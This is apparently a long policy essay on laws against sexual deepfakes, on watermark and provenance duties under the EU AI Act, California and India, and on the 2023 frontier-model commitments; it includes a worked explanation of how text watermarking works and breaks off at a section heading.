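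The Take It Down Act's removal rule applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for what users post. According to the National Law Review, anyone who appears in an intimate image can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states a good-faith belief that they did not consent to its publication, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so a cropped or recoloured version may need a new request.

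The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It opened a complaints website on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. No FTC lawsuit over the duty seems to have been reported so far. Prosecutors have been more active in enforcing the criminal part. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) described a flurry of prosecutions by July and relayed serious questions about the cases.

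The FTC has also tried to use the Act against the makers of nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. It sent warning letters to 12 such companies, complaining that they had no process for victims to request removal, but noted that this was not a formal finding of a violation. A company could apparently resolve the complaint by adding a removal form and keep selling the tool. Congress wrote the removal duty for places where people post images, and it fits poorly with apps that make them.

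### Arkansas and "reasonable safeguards"

A month before Trump signed the federal act, Arkansas had targeted toolmakers directly. Act 827, the Arkansas General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Deepfake Visual Material of a Sexual Nature* (2025), makes it a crime to knowingly create or distribute a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable person without consent. Creating the image is a crime even if nobody else ever sees it.

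The Attorney General can also sue the provider or developer of an image generator that works from written prompts if it produced all or most of the picture and the company lacked "reasonable safeguards" against such material. This test resembles negligence. A company may well be liable if it never installed a filter, but not just because one user got past a good one.

Act 827 does not define a reasonable safeguard. A separate clause lets the victim sue the developer but does not repeat the safeguards condition. Read literally, the Act could let a company with reasonable safeguards defeat a claim by the Attorney General and still lose to the victim over the same picture. A court might apply the condition to the victim's claim too, though nothing in the text requires it to.

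The Texas Legislature was more specific the same year in House Bill 581, on artificial sexual material harmful to minors. The bill listed technical steps such as filtering explicit output before users see it and removing explicit images from training data, both of which only a developer can do.

In 2025, California also extended AB 602, through AB 621, to services that make sexual deepfakes and businesses that knowingly help keep those services running. A payment processor or web host that ignores evidence that a client runs such a service can now be liable. Arkansas created new sections of law instead of extending an existing one.

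### The Grok images

Legislators wrote most of these laws with nudification apps in mind, which usually come from small, obscure companies. But in late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the well-known chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

B2B News (2026) reports that about one such image was posted per minute on X, and that 6,700 were generated per hour during one day in early January. The second rate is more than 100 times the first, so the two must measure different things, and neither is a reliable total. Even the lower rate would mean over 1,400 images a day.

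Governments responded within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January (AFP, *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualized AI images*, 2026) and two days later ordered xAI to stop Grok from creating sexualized deepfakes (OECD, *California Orders xAI to Halt Grok AI's Creation of Sexualized Deepfakes*, 2026). On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed and reduced the risks (The Herald, 2026).

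Musk said that users who made illegal content with Grok would suffer consequences. The 2019 laws took the same approach, and the authorities did pursue some users. *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (Masnick, 2026) reports that police in South Carolina arrested four men on charges involving child sexual abuse material. But victims sued xAI itself, and by July the company was suing a user it accused of making sexual deepfakes. Bonta investigated the product, focusing on a feature that xAI marketed as "spicy mode", which Digital Policy Alert describes as generating explicit content.

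The Grok episode is good evidence that developers' choices affect how much misuse occurs. Early face-swapping required many pictures of the victim, but Grok's users needed only one photograph and a short request, because xAI had decided what the system would accept, whether to offer an explicit mode and where the output would appear. The company could also change those decisions quickly, and within days it began limiting the rate of image generation, though Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026) noted that xAI would not withdraw the feature.

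There is much less evidence about which safeguards work. By autumn, xAI was telling a court that its image tool had "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, and was suing users for getting around them. Independent testing of the tool before and after the changes would show how much the changes achieved.

### Bans in Minnesota and the European Union

Minnesota legislators introduced a bill against nudification tools in 2025, and it became law in May 2026, after the Grok images. The state Senate passed it unanimously, and one House member voted against it. From 1 August, the law bars anyone who runs a website, app or other service from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate part not visible in the original photograph. It also bans advertising such a service. The person depicted can claim up to three times their actual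 damages, and the state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to the Minnesota House.

Minnesota exempts software that requires substantial technological or artistic skill from a person who directs the output (Davis and Pampuch, *Nudification technology*, 2026). The exemption protects Photoshop. But Minnesota has no counterpart to Arkansas's safeguards test, so even excellent filters don't help a general image generator qualify. If ten users evade the filters once each, the penalties could in principle reach $5 million.

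xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction of speech based on its content. The trial judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, and did not discuss whether the company was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) adds, so it reveals little about how the judges view the First Amendment question.

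The EU passed its ban as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to simplify the EU AI Act, the bloc's general law on AI, and to delay some of its duties. Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that negotiators added a ban on nudification after the Grok scandal. They reached agreement on 7 May 2026, and the resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was in force by the end of July. The ban has applied since 2 December.

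It covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider may not put an AI system on the market if generating such material is its intended purpose. A general system breaks the ban if three things are true together:

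- its design makes such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- a user can get that output without significant technical modification;
- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A business or person using a system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

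This test is better than Minnesota's because "reproducible" means that one freak output is not enough, and because the duty to correct misuse would have applied directly to a company that watched sexualised images spread for days. It is also more demanding than Arkansas's, because the safeguards must work reliably and be in place before there is a victim. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such safeguards. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies must comply before they know exactly what officials will accept.

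The phrase about technical modification leaves room for dispute over models that anyone can download. A developer can argue that someone else had to alter its model before it would produce such pictures. But a company that packages the altered model as an easy-to-use app is also a provider, and it can hardly make the same argument.

### One picture under two sets of laws

Suppose a man in Virginia uses a general-purpose AI image service to make a realistic fake nude of a colleague. He posts it on a large social network to humiliate her, and a friend reposts it as a joke.

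In late 2019 a prosecutor could have charged the man, because he spread the picture maliciously and meant to harass the colleague. The friend would probably have escaped prosecution, since he had no such intent. The network was exempt, and the company behind the image service had not spread anything. The Virginia section gave the colleague no right to sue, so she would have needed a general claim such as defamation. The network's own rules determined whether the picture came down.

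In December 2026 the man can also face a federal charge carrying up to two years in prison. The friend is at greater risk than before, because the federal crime covers publication that causes harm even if nobody intended harm. The colleague can ask the network to remove the picture, and if it is still there after 48 hours she can complain to the FTC. She cannot sue the network herself under the Take It Down Act.

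The image company's legal position depends heavily on location. The Virginia General Assembly amended its section again in 2024 to cover obscene images in which the body is not exposed, but the section still puts no duty on toolmakers. If these people lived in Little Rock, the Arkansas Attorney General could sue the company for lacking reasonable safeguards, and the man would have committed a crime before he posted anything. If the company offered the service in the EU, EU regulators could fine it even if the colleague never complained.

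Now suppose the picture shows her in a bikini. Virginia's law requires exposure or obscenity, the Take It Down Act requires nudity or sexual conduct, and the EU ban requires intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. An ordinary bikini picture would probably fall outside all of them. Many of the Grok images were of this kind, so the new duties on companies would not have covered a good part of the episode that helped to produce them. (The law on sexualised images of children is broader in many places.)

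### Free speech objections

American courts had already upheld older laws on real images. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law in *People v. Austin* (2019), and the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld its state's law even under strict scrutiny in *State v. Casillas* (2020). Both courts relied on the victim's privacy. That reasoning does not fully apply to a fake, which reveals no private fact about anybody. But a realistic fake humiliates an identifiable person much as a real image does, and courts have long allowed people to sue over false portrayals and commercial use of their likeness.

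These laws also lack the features that troubled judges in the election cases. They do not depend on whether a picture helps or harms a candidate. AB 602 lets only the person depicted sue, not any voter who received the material, and it exempts work of political or newsworthy value. Very few political arguments require a realistic sexual image of a real person. The laws are also less likely to be challenged, because few people want to go to court for the right to share fake nudes of an acquaintance, whereas Christopher Kohls was proud of the Harris parody and had lawyers ready.

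Duties on platforms and toolmakers are more open to challenge because they also affect lawful speech. Before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, civil liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that 48 hours is too short to check whether a request is honest. The Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith and penalises one that wrongly leaves an unlawful image up, so platforms are safest removing whatever anyone complains about. It provides no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest the removal. A politician could try to suppress an embarrassing but genuine photograph, and somebody hostile to a performer could report material that the performer published willingly. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too, saying that nobody was treated worse online.

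These objections are sound, but they are stronger reasons for better safeguards than for a longer deadline. Even 48 hours is slow for the victim, since other people can save and repost a picture within minutes. A right of reply for the poster and a penalty for knowingly false requests would deal with most of the problem, and copyright law has required both for decades. Figures on how many requests are false would help to settle how serious the problem is, but nobody has published any.

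Minnesota's ban is harder to defend. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for nudification apps or for Musk but calls the law badly drafted and overbroad. A company facing $500,000 for each failure may refuse any request for a human figure with bare skin, including medical illustrations and life drawing. A state could reduce this risk by limiting the ban to nonconsensual images and adding a safeguards test. The Utah Legislature (2026) took a similar approach in House Bill 276, with an effective date of January 2027. The bill would require generation services to verify consent before distributing intimate images, but would protect services that have reasonable safeguards and respond properly to complaints.

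### An ancestor of model safety duties?

The toolmaker laws resemble the duties that legislators have placed on developers of frontier models, but they are probably not the direct source of those duties. Both hold a company responsible for what strangers might do with its system, and under both it matters whether the company's precautions were adequate. But the EU adopted its duties for the most capable general-purpose models in 2024, a year before Arkansas passed Act 827, and those duties respond to catastrophic risks, which have a separate history.

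Any borrowing seems to run from AI safety and general AI law to the laws on sexual deepfakes, not the reverse. A 2025 Arkansas bill on child sexual abuse images defines "adversarial testing" as red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and refers to methods set out by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency (Arkansas General Assembly, 2025). That vocabulary comes from AI safety and computer security, not from older laws on intimate images. The EU likewise added its nudification ban to the existing AI Act. One of the ban's central ideas, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", is a standard term in European product safety law, which is probably the closest thing to a common source for the two kinds of law.

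The toolmaker duties are best seen as a separate branch of law because the idea of regulating developers did not come from the 2019 laws. The duties do address the same harm as those laws and often borrow their definitions. Act 827, for example, identifies victims by "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristics", almost exactly as Virginia's law did.

Deepfake law and frontier AI law could still affect each other through the courts. Frontier AI duties mostly concern disasters that have not happened, so judges may have few chances to decide what counts as an adequate precaution. Sexual deepfakes, however, have identifiable victims and lead to frequent lawsuits. Cases like xAI's will therefore probably produce the first rulings on whether a developer's safeguards were reasonable, or whether a state may penalise a company at all for what its generator produces. Lawyers for AI companies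 will cite those rulings in disputes about much more dangerous capabilities.

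## Watermark and provenance duties outside China

In June 2019 Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which would have made watermarks compulsory across the United States. Anyone who made a realistic fake of a living person without consent, intending it to go online, would have had to label it. A video needed an embedded digital watermark, a written statement shown throughout at the bottom of the picture, and at least one spoken statement. A sound recording needed a spoken statement at the start and another in each two-minute interval after that. A maker who left these out risked a civil penalty of up to $150,000, or up to five years in prison if the purpose was, for example, sexual humiliation or election interference. The bill exempted parody and fiction that no reasonable person would take for real.

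Clarke's bill also covered toolmakers. If a company reasonably expected people to make deepfakes with its software, it would have had to build in a way to add the watermark and notices. But the person making the deepfake would still have decided whether to use them, and someone who wants to deceive viewers will leave them out. The bill died in committee, as did the versions Clarke introduced in 2021 and 2023. It may have influenced California's AB 730, which requires spoken notices at the same two-minute interval in longer recordings. The shared interval is specific enough to suggest that one drafter had seen the other's text.

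Congress found it easier to agree on research. The defence act of December 2019 ordered an intelligence report on foreign use of deepfakes and authorised up to $5 million in prizes for detection tools. A year later, the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act directed the National Science Foundation to support research on manipulated media and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support work on measurements and standards. The next defence act, which became law on 1 January 2021, required yearly reports from the Department of Homeland Security. None of these acts put a duty on companies. NIST later published guidance on marking synthetic content, but it did so under the 2023 executive order on AI, so the 2020 act probably contributed little to it.

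### An industry standard for file histories

The technical standard came from industry. In November 2019 Adobe announced the Content Authenticity Initiative with Twitter and the New York Times Company. Its members wanted honest photographers and publishers to be able to show where a picture came from and how it had been changed, and they left the detection of fakes to others. Adobe, which sells Photoshop, had an obvious interest in a remedy that records edits without restricting them.

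The BBC and Microsoft were working on a similar scheme for news, and in February 2021 the two efforts joined to form the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It released the first full version of its standard in January 2022, ten months before China adopted its rule requiring a hidden mark. Legislators could now ask for a record that met accepted industry standards without having to design the standards themselves.

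Provenance duties fit Paul David's conditions for lock-in better than most other law on synthetic media. A provenance record is useful only if cameras, editing programs and websites can all read it, so each company that adopts the format gives others more reason to adopt it.

Suppose an image service generates a picture of a bridge. Its software then makes a C2PA record in four steps:

1. It writes a few statements about the file, such as the name of the program and the fact that a generative model created the picture.
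2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short code that changes unpredictably if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It combines the statements and the hash in one record and signs the record with the company's private key.
4. It stores the record, the signature and a certificate identifying the company inside the file.

A checking program recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also verifies the signature and confirms that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer. If somebody has painted a crowd onto the bridge with an ordinary editor, the hashes differ and the check fails. An editor that supports C2PA would instead add a second signed record that points back to the first.

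Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) point out in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that nobody can realistically forge such a record without the key, but that a screenshot or an upload that re-encodes the file breaks the link between the record and the picture. A missing record is therefore not evidence of whether a picture is real or fake. A valid record shows who signed the file but does not prove that the scene is real, because someone can point a C2PA camera at a screen showing a fake.

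### How a text watermark works

Plain text cannot hold a signed record, so its mark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number normally determines which one is chosen. A watermark changes the source of that randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "grey" and "overcast" would do equally well.

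Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Stripped down to a single round, and supposing that the model gives the two words a 50% chance each, the method works like this:

1. The software combines a secret key with the last few words and derives a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. Here "grey" might get 1 and "overcast" 0. After other words the scores could be the reverse.
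2. It draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities. It gets "grey" twice a quarter of the time, "overcast" twice a quarter of the time, and one of each half of the time.
3. It keeps the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

In this sentence, "grey" appears 75% of the time. After other words, "overcast" is more likely, so over many sentences each word still appears about half the time and a reader notices nothing.

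The scores do show a pattern, though. The two candidates have different scores half of the time, and the chosen word then scores 1 in 75% of cases. Both candidates score 1 a quarter of the time, and both score 0 the remaining quarter. The chosen word therefore scores 1 with a probability of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a word chosen without the key.

To check a passage, the detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It scores every word and counts the 1s. In unmarked text, about 200 of every 400 words from choices like this one should score 1, with a standard deviation of 10.

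| Passage | Expected 1s | Unmarked passages that score as high by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 400 words, all chosen by the marked model | 250 | Fewer than 1 in a million |
| The same, after someone has disrupted half of the scores | 225 | About 7 in 1,000 |
| 400 human words, of which the model changed 20 | 202.5 | About 40 in 100 |
| 16 words, all chosen by the marked model | 10 | About 23 in 100 |

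The second row implies that a university that treated 225 as proof would wrongly accuse about 70 students if it tested 10,000 honest essays. An editor can also disrupt half of the scores by changing far fewer than half of the words, because each score depends on the words just before it.

The real method runs many rounds for each word, so it can work with less text than this example suggests. But it works only where the model has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable word is "Mathematica", so both draws return it and the score carries no information. Factual passages and computer code carry less of the watermark for the same reason.

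### From article 52 to article 50

Article 52 of the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 would have required people who made deepfakes to disclose that the content was artificial. The rule applied to anyone who used an AI system to make images, audio or video that resembled real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. It had exceptions for law enforcement, free expression and the arts. The rule did not cover text, and the draft did not require companies that made the generators to mark the output.

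Article 50 of the final act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. Under article 50(2), providers of generative systems must mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as artificial. Under article 50(4), deployers, meaning those who use the systems professionally, must tell people when content is a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

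If a tourist board generates a realistic video of crowds at a real but nearly deserted beach, the company that runs the generator must mark the file, and the tourist board must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the video shows a dragon over an invented sea, the company must still mark the file, but the tourist board doesn't have to tell viewers. A teenager who makes the beach video at home for fun doesn't have to tell them either, because the act does not count purely personal use as deployment. For evidently artistic or satirical works, the deployer need only disclose in a way that does not spoil the work, which is less demanding than the notice that a judge struck down in California's AB 2839.

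Meding and Sorge (2024) argue in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* that the boundaries are too vague. Article 50(2) exempts tools that assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, but the act defines neither. Some Samsung phones recognise the moon in a photograph and add texture that the camera could not have captured. Google's "Best Take" feature swaps faces between several group shots so that everybody is smiling with open eyes. Both tools improve ordinary snapshots, but both produce a picture of something the camera did not record at that moment. A company that guesses wrong can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

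The Commission has since written guidelines that give spelling and grammar correction as an example of standard editing. It approved their content in July 2026, but they would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages (European Commission, 2026). Edits to images of faces or the moon are harder to classify than spelling corrections.

### Did the EU borrow from China or the United States?

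The deployer's disclosure duty in article 50(4) of the EU AI Act clearly comes from article 52 of the Commission's April 2021 draft, including the phrase about content that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In January 2021, the European Parliament had already asked for creators to label deepfakes as "not original". Neither article 50 nor its recitals cite a Chinese or American rule.

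The requirement for a machine-readable mark is harder to trace because negotiators added it in late 2023, and the 2021 draft had no earlier version of it. By then China had been requiring providers to add hidden marks for most of a year. But leading American AI companies had also promised the White House that July to develop watermarks, and in October the G7 governments had asked developers to do the same in a code of conduct that the European Commission helped to write. The G7 request applies only "where technically feasible", and article 50(2) has nearly the same condition. Such phrases are common in EU law, so the similarity is only modest evidence of influence, but the G7 code is the most likely outside influence because the Commission worked on both texts.

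It seems less likely that the EU modelled its rules on China's. Both require a hidden mark and a visible label, but China makes the generating service responsible for both, while the EU makes whoever publishes the content responsible for the visible label. Clarke's 2019 bill also combined a watermark with visible notices, and no evidence connects either the bill or the Chinese rules to the EU's.

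### The code of practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technology allows, but doesn't specify a method. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, does. A provider that signs the code must normally embed an imperceptible watermark in the content and, if the file can hold metadata, add digitally signed metadata recording that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. Plain text needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark.

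The provider must also give people a free way to check for its marks. For plain text, it may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because the results may be misleading. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together to some degree, for example through a public sign in the content that shows which company's detector to use.

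The EU code and the Chinese rules differ on surveillance. China requires providers to log output they supply without a visible label. Under the EU code, logging output is optional and cannot replace a watermark. The drafters also ruled out any general commitment to store what users type.

Meding and Sorge had expected that providers would in practice need a visible mark, because article 50(5) requires information to reach people clearly. The code instead requires providers to present their detection results clearly and makes a button for adding a visible label optional. Deployers who sign the code must use an icon built around the letters "AI", or a short spoken notice if the content is only audio.

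Signing is voluntary. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, found the code adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. The European Commission reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of that month. Its examples for the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that does not sign must persuade national authorities, case by case, that its own methods are good enough. But signing brings no legal presumption of compliance, according to a recital in the European Union's 2026 amendments.

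The Commission proposed those amendments in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before article 50, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. New systems have had to mark their output since 2 August 2026. The amendments also gave systems already on the market until 2 December, so the duty now covers both. Deployers' duties were not delayed.

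### Claude's text watermark

PPC Land reports that Anthropic updated a help page on 10 August 2026 to explain how its Claude models would mark text and files. The company published a longer explanation four days later. It cited the AI Act as its reason for the marking. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to restrict it by region, so the EU law now also affects Claude users outside the EU.

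By early December, the table in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for both older and newer Claude models. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Images and other supported files get a C2PA record, which anyone can check for, but only approved organisations and some business customers can use the text detector.

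The most common objection is that watermarks can flag text people wrote themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that text may test positive even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. Stan adds in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026) that the act exempts proofreading, and that a newspaper can publish an unlabeled article written entirely by AI.

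Anthropic answers that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrections leave too little to detect. The example above supports this, since changing 20 words out of 400 barely moves the score. Translation is still a problem, because Claude chooses every word. If a Portuguese novelist asks Claude to translate her own chapter into English, the mark will be as strong as if Claude had invented the plot. Anthropic accepts that a positive result cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Some people who use the detector to judge students or job applicants will forget this.

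Stan's comparison with the newspaper article is also fair. The article's text still has the hidden mark, but its readers get no label and cannot use the detector. For now, the text watermark helps regulators, researchers and journalists much more than the public. Limiting access makes sense, though, because a public detector would also make it easier to accuse people wrongly and to test which edits remove the mark.

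Other complaints are weaker. Some users feared that watermarking would make the writing worse, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts rejected this. Google DeepMind had tested watermarking on live Gemini traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* carried a prediction that Claude would lose customers, but those customers would have few alternatives because the other large developers that signed the code must also watermark text. On privacy, Anthropic states that neither the mark nor the key identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. The metadata that China requires, by contrast, includes a reference number for each item.

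Removal is a more serious problem. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer, Guillaume Meyer, soon released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite also removes the watermark. The people most likely to remove it are those with something to hide, which was also the weakness of Clarke's bill. But the EU mark is on by default, so it should at least catch people who don't think to remove it.

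All this goes well beyond the fake videos that first made marking seem urgent. The AI Act's definition of a deepfake excludes text. The code justifies marking more broadly, on the grounds that people increasingly struggle to tell synthetic material from human work and that AI can produce it in quantities that help fraud, impersonation and manipulation. Those are good reasons for marking ten thousand fake product reviews, but much less convincing ones for marking a cover letter, whose reader probably wants to know whether the applicant's claims are true.

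EU negotiators may have found it easier to add "text" to a list of media than to write a separate rule for it. If so, this is a mild case of path dependence, in which a tool chosen for pictures spread to text, where it works less well. China also extended its labels to text, but did not require watermarks.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its own marking law, SB 942, in September 2024. It applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. They have three main duties, all limited to images, video and audio:

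- They must put a hidden disclosure in the output with the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier, as far as this is feasible and reasonable.
- They must *offer* the user a visible disclosure that an ordinary person would understand. The user decides whether to include it.
- They must provide a free public tool that checks whether their system made or altered a file.

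A company that licenses its generator to another business must also require that business to keep the hidden disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

CREATe calls California's SB 942 "very similar" to article 50 of the EU AI Act and suggests that Anthropic's watermark may also help it comply with the California law. The two laws are similar for images, video and audio, but SB 942 does not cover text. It could therefore explain the provenance records in Claude's files, but not the watermark in Claude's text.

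A second act, AB 853 of 2025, extended the scheme to companies that handle a file before or after the generator does. From January 2027, social media, search and file-sharing platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data and show users what it contains. They may not knowingly remove it. Websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly supply one that does not put the hidden disclosure in its output. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let buyers include a record of the device and the time in their pictures.

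These additions address a weakness that C2PA could not fix by itself, since a signed record is useless if the next website deletes it. They also suit American law better than California's attempt to make platforms remove election deepfakes, because a platform has to pass on information already in the file and does not have to judge whether a post is deceptive. That may help them withstand challenges under the First Amendment and Section 230, but a platform could still argue that the state is compelling it to speak.

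On the inheritance test, SB 942 has little connection with the state's 2019 deepfake laws. Legislators added it to the business code as a new chapter, and it neither amends nor cites AB 730 or AB 602. AB 853 has a more recent precursor in AB 3211, a 2024 bill by the same author, Assembly Member Buffy Wicks, which proposed duties for platforms and camera makers but failed in the state Senate.

The EU also influenced California's timetable, though not the duties, which California had written a year earlier. SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853 moved that to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's article 50 began to apply. New California laws usually start on 1 January, and 2 August was a Sunday in the middle of summer, so the legislators almost certainly chose the date to let companies prepare for both laws together.

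### India's rules of 2026

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The new duties cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to take for genuine. The definition excludes text on its own, as well as routine editing, such as colour correction or compression, that does not change the material's meaning.

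A service that lets people make such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier, as far as technically feasible. It must also use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making certain illegal material, including non-consensual sexual images and false documents. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India must ask users to declare synthetic material before they post it, check the declaration by technical means and label the material if it is synthetic.

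The government had proposed in October 2025 that a label cover at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of a sound recording. Officials dropped the figure after companies objected. The proposal was a milder version of the type-size rule in California's AB 2839.

| | EU, article 50 | California, SB 942 and AB 853 | India, 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Audio, images, video and text | Audio, images and video | Audio and visual material that looks real |
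| Visible label | Deployer labels deepfakes and some public-interest text | Provider offers one; user decides | Toolmaker and large platforms add one |
| Platforms | No specific duty | Show and keep provenance data from 2027 | Collect and check users' declarations |
| Camera makers | No duty | Offer a record from 2028 | No duty |
| In force | 2 August 2026; existing systems by 2 December | 2 August 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

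India enforces the rules mainly by threatening to withdraw legal immunity from platforms that knowingly ignore them. This immunity is India's counterpart to Section 230, which American states cannot withdraw. The same amendment cut the time for removing material after an official order from 36 hours to three, which leaves platforms little time to question an order. To keep their immunity, platforms may well remove or label more than the rules require.

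India's labelling duty can be traced to earlier government advisories. In November 2023 a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna went viral, and the information technology ministry began sending platforms advisories about deepfakes. An advisory of March 2024 asked services to label synthetic material or embed a "permanent unique metadata or identifier". The 2026 rules show two of the four kinds of trace, since they come from the same ministry and repeat most of that wording.

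India's platform duties look closer to China's. Like China's 2025 labelling measures, they combine a user's declaration, a technical check by the platform and a notice to viewers. A regulator who started with viral clips on social media could have arrived at the same three steps independently. The Indian rules cite only Indian law, but that is weak evidence against borrowing, because an Indian ministry would have had little reason to acknowledge a Chinese source.

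## Where the duties on frontier models came from

The strongest form of the path dependence claim is that rules for face-swap videos led to today's duties on companies that build frontier models. That would mean legislators are using ideas first developed for doctored videos to manage the risk of engineered pandemics. The claim looks most plausible in 2023, when the same documents covered both watermarks and tests for dangerous capabilities.

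### The commitments and the executive order of 2023

Deepfakes helped put AI on Washington's agenda. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing in May 2023 with a clone of his voice reading a statement ChatGPT had written. When President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, he told the audience he had watched a deepfake of himself and thought, "When the hell did I say that?"

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated audio and visual content, though not for text. Several others concerned the models themselves. The companies promised to test new models for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and to protect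 unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who steals them run the model.

The British government combined the same subjects that autumn in a list of nine safety practices published before its AI summit at Bletchley Park. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses all nine. "Identifiers of AI-generated material" is sixth, between reporting vulnerabilities and research on AI's risks.

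Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, went further than either list because parts of it were binding. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

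Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical top speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training takes longer because no cluster runs at its theoretical top speed.

The order covered watermarks in a separate section, and that section put no duty on AI companies. It required the Commerce Department to report on ways of marking and detecting synthetic content, and the White House budget office to write guidance on labelling the government's own material. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

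### Separate origins for the two halves

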